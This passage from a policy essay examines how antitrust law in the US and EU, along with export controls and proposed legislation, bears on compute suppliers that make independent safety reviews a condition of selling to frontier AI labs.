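A dominant supplier should still expect an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in August 2026 that the biggest competitive risks in AI were in inputs such as chips and energy, where monopolies could squeeze AI developers (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*).

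### When companies refuse together

Section 1 is much stricter about agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts condemn some of them, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Courts sometimes do the same with a *group boycott*, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone or to deal only on agreed terms.

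Klor's was a small appliance shop in San Francisco, next door to a Broadway-Hale department store. It claimed that ten manufacturers and their distributors had agreed among themselves and with Broadway-Hale not to sell to Klor's, or to sell only on much worse terms. The defendants answered that shoppers could buy the same brands at hundreds of other shops nearby. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that such a boycott was illegal even if the victim was too small for its closure to affect the market.

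*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is closer to the compute business. The American Gas Association tested gas burners for safety and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant's burner twice failed to get the seal, and gas utilities that belonged to the association refused to supply gas for it. Radiant claimed that its burner was safer than approved ones and that its competitors influenced the tests. The Court ruled that the complaint, if true, described a per se violation. A group of cloud providers that refused to run any model without their own association's approval would be doing much the same thing.

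The Court later narrowed the rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of about a hundred stationery shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that judges should weigh the effects of such an expulsion unless the group has market power or controls something the expelled member needs in order to compete. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court said that judges had generally limited the per se rule to cases in which powerful firms boycott customers or suppliers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

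A good cause doesn't exempt a boycott from the per se rule. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., stopped accepting new cases defending poor people until the city raised their fees. They argued, plausibly, that better pay would mean better representation. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court condemned the boycott without weighing that benefit, because the lawyers had jointly fixed the price of their own work.

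A lab might argue that a joint safety condition is a form of price-fixing, even though the suppliers wouldn't be asking for more money. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court treated an agreement among beer wholesalers to stop giving interest-free credit as a form of price-fixing. The lab could say that a condition costing it $1 billion is likewise part of the price of its compute. This argument is probably weak, because the suppliers wouldn't receive the $1 billion.

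### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

If a court agreed to weigh the effects of a joint condition, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would make it very difficult for the suppliers to persuade the court to count safety as a benefit.

The society had about 69,000 members, some 12,000 of whom were consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics barred them from bidding against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer first, largely on reputation, and discuss the fee afterwards. If they couldn't agree, the client could approach someone else. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding would reward the cheapest engineer, who would take less care over the design and leave the public with unsafe structures.

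The trial court didn't decide whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't have to. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts applying the rule of reason consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public in a particular industry. Congress had already decided that for almost every industry when it passed the Sherman Act. He called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The engineers could ask Congress for an exception if they thought bidding was too dangerous, but they couldn't make one themselves.

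People who want to slow AI development often say that competition makes labs careless. Suppliers that jointly held labs back for this reason would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers, and the Court has not become more receptive to it since. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, the Court noted that it had regularly rejected requests to exempt restraints of trade on the ground that they served important social goals.

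Under the engineers' case, safety can't excuse an agreement that suppresses competition, but it can still be the motive for one that doesn't. Stevens also accepted that professional norms can promote competition, and the engineers' ban was unusually broad, since it covered simple projects as well as complex ones. Requiring labs to admit an independent evaluator might even help competition, by letting a hospital or bank compare models whose safety it can't judge for itself. It would be much harder to argue that requiring labs to hold back every new model for six months helps competition.

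Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient with frontier AI because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the transaction. But harm to outsiders is not unique to AI, since a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer. Felstead also doubts that a lab's chief lawyer would want to spend years in court testing the idea. One respondent to a November 2026 survey of antitrust experts, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), cited the engineers' case and warned that if agencies could weigh safety against competition, they might start weighing many other social goals too.

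### The European rules

The European Union's ban on anti-competitive agreements, Article 101 of its main treaty on how the Union functions, covers those that restrict competition by their *object* or their effect. A restriction by object is roughly the European version of a per se violation, because the authorities needn't prove that it had any effect. Even then, the companies can escape the ban by proving four things:

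- the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- the restrictions are indispensable to it
- substantial competition remains.

Three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them and needed bank accounts to operate. One of the banks argued that Akcenta had been trading in Slovakia without the necessary licence. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was irrelevant under competition law, because enforcing the licensing rules was a job for public authorities. The same reasoning would probably apply to compute suppliers that jointly cut off a lab for breaking a safety law.

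The court has accepted some restrictions with a public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), it let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably think this necessary for the proper practice of law. But the court made clear in its December 2023 rulings on football and speed skating that this exception doesn't apply to restrictions by object, so it is very unlikely to protect a boycott.

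Article 102 covers dominant companies, and the court presumes that a company is dominant if it has half the market. Under *Bronner* (1998), such a company must give another company access to its facilities only if access is indispensable, refusal is likely to eliminate the other company as a competitor, and there is no objective justification for refusing. The court is stricter about existing customers. In *United Brands* (1978), it held that a dominant supplier can't stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders are ordinary.

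In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court accepted that a dominant company may refuse to connect an outside app to its platform if the connection would compromise the platform's security. This would help a cloud provider protecting its own machines more than one worried about what a lab's model might do elsewhere.

Companies have more freedom to cooperate on standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The guidelines give more leeway to sustainability standards, and their definition of sustainability includes upholding human rights. AI safety standards might qualify on that basis, as the United Nations' principles for business would suggest, but nobody has tested this.

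### Three ways to impose the same condition

If suppliers make the quarterly review by an independent evaluator a condition of sale, the condition's legality depends much more on whether they decide to require it separately or together than on its terms.

#### One supplier acts alone

Amazon could decide on its own to put the review into its next contract with every frontier lab, and announce the decision. This would be very safe under *Colgate* and the rule of reason, and probably lawful in Europe too, particularly if the condition applied only to new capacity.

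The antitrust risk arises if Google and Microsoft later adopt the same condition, because a lab might then allege a secret agreement. Similar behaviour isn't illegal by itself, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a plaintiff has had to present facts that suggest an agreement before the case can go ahead. But executives' public statements can provide such facts. For example, Amodei published an essay on the morning of 12 September 2026 arguing that labs should slow down. Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had all endorsed it by that evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

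Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a deal, and a judge may well dismiss the case. But the case shows how quickly such statements can lead to a lawsuit. A supplier should therefore announce what it will do, and never say that its plans depend on competitors doing the same.

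#### Three suppliers refuse the same lab

Suppose Oracle and two other cloud providers with no frontier models of their own learn that a lab has dismissed its evaluator. The three agree not to rent computing capacity to the lab until it takes the evaluator back.

This is a group boycott, and if the three suppliers control enough of the compute the lab needs, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* supports condemning it outright. Their best reply is that none of them competes with the lab, so this isn't the kind of boycott the Court described in the dentists' case. A judge might accept that and weigh the boycott's effects instead. But the refusal would plainly harm the lab's ability to compete, and under the engineers' case the suppliers can't count public safety benefits against that harm. They could argue that customers would trust AI more and buy more of it, but they would struggle to explain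 why this required a joint refusal when each of them was free to refuse alone.

The last point would also be a problem for them in Europe, where they would have to show that the restriction was indispensable. Few company lawyers would approve such an agreement, however dangerous the lab. Even in an emergency, one provider warning the others of an attack is much less risky than all of them agreeing on a response. Each can then suspend the model under its own contract and record its reasons.

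#### Suppliers separately adopt an outside standard

In the third scenario, an independent body publishes a standard for reviews of frontier labs. Labs, evaluators, suppliers and public-interest groups can help write it, and each supplier decides for itself whether to include the standard in its contracts.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with people they had recruited to vote against plastic conduit, and the Court let a verdict against one of the makers stand. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with AI safety within existing law,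 but another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anti-competitive standards.

The way suppliers adopt the standard could still turn it into an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter naming all of them and asking each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each could see that the plan would work only if the others joined, and the Court inferred an agreement from what they did next. So the standards body shouldn't collect promises that depend on what other suppliers promise. Each supplier should also set its own deadlines, discounts and penalties, and get its certificates directly from the evaluator without discussing them with competitors.

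Acting alone is slower than an agreement, and a single supplier that doesn't adopt the standard can undermine the others. But the drug makers that refused to supply drugs for executions also acted individually, and they cut off the last source in about five years. Compute suppliers might take longer because they would have much more revenue at stake.

### When the supplier builds competing models

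When Google sets a safety condition for Anthropic, the contract is also an agreement between competitors. If the contract stopped Anthropic from releasing a model until Google was satisfied, one lab could limit another's output, which is among the restraints that courts most readily condemn. A judge would probably still apply the rule of reason, because the condition would be part of a genuine supply contract, but Anthropic would have a much stronger case than it would against a supplier that doesn't develop models. Google would therefore face less legal risk if the condition required a review but left the release decision to Anthropic.

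Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models, so if they jointly refused to supply Anthropic, they could not argue, as Oracle could, that they don't compete with it. Three powerful suppliers would be withholding a necessary input from a competitor, which is close to the classic illegal boycott.

European courts are particularly skeptical of safety claims from competitors. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, made it hard for customers to buy its cartridges without also buying its nails, and said that other companies' nails were dangerous. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), the EU's lower court held that it is not a dominant company's task to remove products it considers dangerous from the market on its own initiative. Britain had laws against unsafe products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti could have complained to those authorities. A dominant cloud provider that cut off a competing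 lab would have to explain why it hadn't gone to the authorities instead. It could respond that few authorities can order a lab to stop training a model.

A supplier with its own models can also use a standards body against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes safety rules for boilers. In 1971 the vice-chairman of the relevant committee was an official of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device. He helped to draft a question to the society and to shape its answer, which his company then used to tell customers that a newcomer's device was unsafe. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A body that sets standards for AI reviews should therefore keep Google's staff out of any decision about whether Anthropic has complied, and vice versa.

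### How the gene-synthesis companies did it

Companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers together since 2009, apparently without any challenge from an antitrust authority. They manufacture genetic sequences that customers send them, so a careless company could supply parts of a dangerous virus. Five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which says its members now have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

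Under the consortium's *Harmonized Screening Protocol*, each member compares every ordered gene with a shared database of sequences from regulated pathogens, and an expert examines close matches. Members also check each customer's identity, apply stricter checks to anyone ordering a pathogen sequence, and keep their records for at least eight years. Each member reserves the right to refuse an order and to notify the authorities.

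That last point is probably the most important legally. The members have agreed on how to look for danger, but a customer refused by one member can still ask another, which will run its own checks. The consortium has other advantages that compute suppliers could copy. Its database starts from lists of pathogens that governments already control, and the US government published screening guidance in 2010, so it would be hard to accuse the companies of inventing the problem to hurt someone. Also, most of their customers are researchers and drug developers who don't compete with them.

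Compute suppliers would have to be more careful than gene-synthesis companies. They would be applying their standard to a handful of labs, some of which compete with them. A lab that fails could lose much of its business, whereas a biologist may lose only one order. Gene-synthesis companies also check what they are about to make, which they understand well, while a safety condition concerns how the customer runs its lab.

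The screening has serious gaps. In 2024 the biosecurity researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, 36 of which shipped them. Companies outside the consortium can also save money by screening less. Common rules that leave each company free to decide may be legal partly because they are lenient, and antitrust law gives the companies little room to make them stricter.

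### Research on labs that cooperate

Most scholarship on AI and antitrust concerns agreements between labs, but much of it also applies to suppliers. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), an early and thorough study by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines proposals such as joint safety research, shared auditing, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that was close to building human-level AI. The paper concentrates on EU law and concludes that companies could lawfully pursue many of these proposals if they designed them carefully, for instance by limiting what they share.

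In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more ambitious scheme. When a lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the lab stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop developing similar models. The labs resume once they can meet agreed safety thresholds. The table gives Felstead's view of the antitrust risk in each version, with the closest equivalent for suppliers.

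| Version | Antitrust risk for the labs | Equivalent for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Each supplier sets its own condition |
| Labs promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Suppliers agree to refuse a lab |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | In between | Each supplier relies on the same evaluator |
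| A law requires the pause | Very little | Suppliers comply with the law |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Suppliers have the same problem, but they are a little better off if they separately rely on the same evaluator, because a bad review then affects only the lab that received it. In the pausing scheme, one lab's failed test also stops its competitors' work, and Felstead thinks this makes even the shared auditor look like a joint restraint.

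### Guidance and the bill in Congress

American companies have less official guidance on cooperation than they did a few years ago. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in late 2024 and had not replaced them by August 2026, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by supporters of a new exemption. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines, and several organisations asked that these cover AI. One of them, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), wanted clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

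Guidance would only partly reassure suppliers because, unlike an exemption, it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would protect two kinds of cooperation on listed dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. Companies could exchange information and assistance. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

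The bill's sponsors were apparently thinking of AI developers, but it protects any "non-Federal entities", which would include cloud providers and chip sellers. A joint refusal to rent machines for a dangerous training run is arguably an agreement to limit training. The bill's statement that it doesn't permit boycotting applies only to the exchange of information and assistance. So three suppliers that notified the department first might be able to jointly refuse to supply a lab, which would be a major change from *Klor's*.

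The suppliers would still take a considerable risk. If somebody sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. Oracle might manage that, but Google would have great difficulty if the lab was Anthropic. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop the refusal if it was likely to increase the dangers overall, for example by driving the lab to a less secure provider. The department would have to withhold the notice from public requests for information, so the people the refusal was meant to protect might never learn the reasons for it.

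The bill's prospects look poor. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation. But after Amodei asked in September for a waiver for certain safety conversations, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption. By October the Trump administration was calling the labs' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside the government agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

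Suppliers can do some things without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Suppliers could describe a proposed standard to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Just Security criticizes these letters for often taking months. That delay is a serious drawback when researchers have just found a dangerous flaw, but it matters much less for a contract term that a supplier plans to introduce next year.

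A 2004 law offers some protection to the body that writes the standard, but not to the suppliers that take part. If the body notifies the government, courts must judge its standard-setting by the rule of reason, and it owes only actual damages if it loses.

Suppliers are also free to lobby together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that rival companies don't violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would hurt other competitors. The subscribers suing the four labs told the court that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

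## Asking a government to require the condition

A law could require the same quarterly review that a supplier might write into its contracts. The simplest version would ban selling or renting more than a set amount of compute to a developer that lacks a valid certificate from an approved evaluator. A cloud provider would check the certificate before switching on the machines, and would not have to decide which labs deserve compute.

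| | Private condition | Law that works through suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The supplier, or a body whose standard it adopts | A legislature or agency |
| Which labs must meet it | Those that need this supplier | Every lab above the threshold, including those with their own data centres if the law covers them |
| Who orders a cut-off | The supplier, subject to the contract | The agency, subject to the courts |
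| When it could start | With the next contract | Often years later |
| What can end it | Expiry, a waiver or a better offer | Repeal, or a decision not to enforce it |

### Know your customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute suppliers to identify their clients, keep records and report suspicious activity, much as banks must. This *know-your-customer scheme* would mainly cover cloud providers, but could be extended to chip sellers and companies that use their own data centres. It would apply only to customers whose total number of operations exceeds a threshold.

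Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at the amount of compute used for models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Anthropic now spends about that much on compute every half day, so a threshold fixed at that level would cover many companies far from the frontier. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Providers would watch for customers reaching 50% and then 80% of the threshold, and would end a customer's access at 100% if the checks were still incomplete.

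For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record the company's registration, its directors, its *beneficial owners* (people who control it or own at least a quarter of it), the general purpose of the computing and any subtenants. The provider would report only customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile to the government. The government would write that profile, which might include being on an American blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the best current models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or end service.

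Only the last of these signs has much to do with what the customer is building, and none shows how careful the customer is. Egan and Heim suggest building on the voluntary safety promises that leading labs had just made at the White House. If the government made those promises compulsory, providers could ask a lab to confirm that it was keeping them before giving it access. The scheme could therefore include a safety condition, but the government would have to write it first.

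Banks' experience suggests that such duties achieve little until someone enforces them. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A lab could similarly split its work among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to compare customer lists, perhaps using cryptography that reveals only shared customers. They also ask for official guidance on whether antitrust law allows this.

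At least one large supplier wanted such duties. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for know-your-customer rules to make AI development more accountable, and Microsoft included them in its published plan for governing AI. Supporting a duty that also binds Amazon and Google is much easier for Microsoft than adopting one alone.

### Making suppliers refuse

A year later Heim and colleagues, who included Egan, proposed that providers also help enforce rules on the labs. A provider would withhold compute above a threshold until the lab proved that it had notified the government or obtained its approval. The provider would also refuse to serve a lab that a regulator had denied a licence. If a lab later broke the rules, the provider could slow the lab's work, reduce its share of the machines or stop a single job. The government would first need a channel for talking to providers,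 a process for labs to appeal, and formal rules on when a lab may have compute at a given scale.

Heim and colleagues also mention that providers could add safety rules to their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government.

Even a government that can regulate labs directly can benefit from involving their suppliers. A supplier's delivery records are evidence that the lab can't alter, and the supplier can shut off the machines if the lab ignores a government order. A supplier may also notice a large developer that the government has never heard of, though the government doesn't need help identifying well-known labs such as Anthropic.

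This works badly when the supplier and the developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from fast progress. They suggested extra outside scrutiny, rules to keep providers independent of their customers, and perhaps licences for providers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic has since become so large that the warning is more pressing now.

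### What the United States has required so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to combining compute reporting with safety. Developers of the largest models had to report their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of *red-team* tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Companies had to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

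Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order had no method for checking the labs' reports. The government could use it to make a provider restrict an account only where foreign customers had a pattern of malicious cyber activity, so it could not make a provider cut off a lab for careless training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said the checks would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American competitiveness. The department had not finalized the rules when Biden left office. The identity checks originated in an order Trump issued in 2021, so revoking Biden's order did not remove the basis for them.

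The more ambitious *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that it also controlled the export of closed model weights and set baseline security duties, due to start a year later, for approved data centres. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced".

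#### Conditions on chip exports

The Trump administration has applied many of the withdrawn rule's controls in individual cases, including "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip licences in the Middle East, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026).

The terms for China are the most detailed. Since January 2026 the bureau has considered licences for certain chips case by case. The exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and the Chinese recipient must vet its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* adds that the application must describe the physical security of the site. If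 the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on them to a user not named in the licence without the bureau's agreement.

This last term is a re-transfer consent clause for the trained model. It shows that a government can attach conditions to what a buyer makes with chips as well as to the chips themselves. A compute supplier concerned with safety would want to do the same.

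The November 2026 rule, in force since the 19th, deals with customers who rent chips they can't buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports.

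| Measure | What it attached to compute | Did it cover a lab's safety practices? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Reports on large clusters and foreign training runs | Yes, but only through reports that labs made themselves |
| Proposal of January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never enforced | Licences by country, and security duties for data centres | Security only |
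| China licence policy of January 2026 | Customer checks, site security, limits on who gets the weights | Security only |
| Remote access rule of November 2026 | Licences that depend on headquarters and destination | No |

None of the export conditions requires a lab to test its models or admit an evaluator. An American lab that skipped every safety test could buy as many chips as it could afford, while a very careful lab headquartered in Beijing would need a licence. In June 2026 the bureau confirmed that its chip controls depend on where a company is headquartered, not where it operates (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). The November rule does distinguish by use in one case, exempting systems that recommend products or videos on commercial websites.

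Still, the export rules can bind later owners of the chips, which a seller's contract generally can't. Under the November rule, a data centre that starts serving restricted customers years after the export needs a licence then, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. A government that wanted to attach a safety condition to exported chips could do so the same way.

### The proposals of 2026

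The White House has asked more of AI labs in 2026, but it has not involved their suppliers. A June executive order asked labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review is voluntary, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The September accord is also voluntary.

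Amodei calls for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The evaluators could work for a public agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. The plan uses compute to decide which models need testing, but it assigns no role to the companies that supply the compute.

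Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, go further and offer four ways for the government to slow development:

- a temporary pause on making models more capable
- minimum shares of compute for serving outside users (say 70%) and for safety research that the lab publishes (say 25%)
- a rule that labs may use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, to automate AI research
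- a limit on the risk a lab may create, for example a chance of less than 1% a month of an existential catastrophe.

Auditors inside the labs would enforce most of this. The second option depends on knowing how much compute a lab has, so the auditors would have good reason to ask suppliers for delivery totals, but the proposal doesn't make suppliers responsible for anything.

Suppliers may have dropped out of these plans because the problem has changed. In 2023 Egan and Heim wanted suppliers to help the government find out who was building frontier models. By September 2026 the heads of the main American labs were signing an accord at the White House, and the government's difficulty was learning what went on inside their companies. Suppliers are much less useful for that. But neither plan specifies who would stop a lab that defied an order, and a cloud provider could stop one within minutes.

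### What a law would add

A law requiring the condition would address the objection that nobody elected the supplier. It could also bind labs that run on their own companies' machines, and it would let several suppliers refuse to sell to the same lab with little antitrust risk.

The threat of a cut-off would become more believable as well. Amazon would lose as much as before by cutting Anthropic off, but the decision would no longer be Amazon's. Its managers could say, as Parmelin did when he refused the Gepard ammunition, that the law left them no choice. The lab would also lose more from a cut-off. In the earlier example, losing one supplier for six months cost the lab $6 billion. If the lab rents all its compute and every supplier must refuse it, the same six months would cost it $20 billion. It would then accept a $1 billion safety condition if it put the chance of a cut-off above 5%,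 compared with 17% before.

### What a law could cost

Laws take a long time to make. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Egan and Heim warned a year later that Chinese companies could rent the same chips through the cloud. The rule on overseas data centres took effect in November 2026, over three years after that warning, even though much of Washington wanted to act on the subject. Amodei warns that an AI system can go from "an amusing toy" to something vastly more powerful in the years Congress may need to pass a law.

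The same gap shows that customers will look for compute elsewhere. Egan and Heim feared that strict American rules would push customers who value privacy towards countries with looser rules, and over time weaken American suppliers. A frontier lab can't move hundreds of thousands of chips to another country quickly, but it can choose where to build its next data centre. American export rules already apply to American chips abroad, so moving would help a lab less than it would help a company in most other industries. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that the United States use this power to allow sales of its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum AI standards. That would make safety a condition of sale worldwide, although other governments might resent Washington for setting it.

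*Regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is also likely here. Egan and Heim point out that the companies would know far more about the technology than a new government unit would, and recommend that the unit recruit outside researchers and learn from foreign regulators. Microsoft's early support is useful, but the company sells both compute and models, so it would be advising on rules for its own customers and competitors.

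#### A switch in political hands

The most serious risk is that a government would use this power against a lab it dislikes. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. If it could also have ordered every cloud provider to stop serving Anthropic, it could have threatened to cut off everyone else's access to Claude.

Careful drafting can reduce this danger. Amodei would limit the power to block models to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their risk limit is more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence than their other options, because assessing risk is subjective. A minister can more easily pressure an assessor to find a model too dangerous than pretend that a review never took place. So a law that lets officials cut off compute should probably require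 factual grounds, such as a missing certificate, and give the lab a court hearing first, except in an emergency.

It also matters which officials hold the power. Egan and Heim would give it to a specialist unit in the Commerce Department. But although that department issued the November chip rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

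Politics can still interfere when safety conditions are left entirely to contracts. An official who wanted to hurt a lab could quietly press its cloud provider to find the lab in breach of contract, and a court might never hear about it. Under a statute, the government would at least have to give its order openly.

### A contract in the meantime

Since a law may take years, a supplier could set its own condition now and replace it later. But this could make a law less likely. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration already prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the accord. If Google and Amazon began requiring reviews, officials could say that the market had solved the problem, even though the labs with their own data centres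 had promised nothing.

The gene-synthesis companies began screening orders 17 years ago, and less careful competitors can still undercut them, which is some reason for concern. Voluntary screening may have reduced the pressure on lawmakers to require it, or they might have done nothing anyway.

A private condition can also make a law easier to pass. It would show what a quarterly review costs, whether there are enough evaluators, and which deadlines labs can meet. A supplier that had lost business to less demanding competitors would have a financial reason to lobby for a law that bound them as well. A government may also still consider a law after companies make voluntary promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start"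 (quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)).

The delay seems the greater danger, because a supplier that waits for Congress gives up whatever influence it has over the contracts it signs this year. But the supplier should still support a law publicly and publish how often labs miss their reviews, so that lawmakers can see where the contracts fail. The contract could also include a term ending the private condition once a law at least as strict takes effect. Given what happened to the 2023 order and the AI Diffusion Rule, that term should also restore the condition if the government repeals the law or stops enforcing it.
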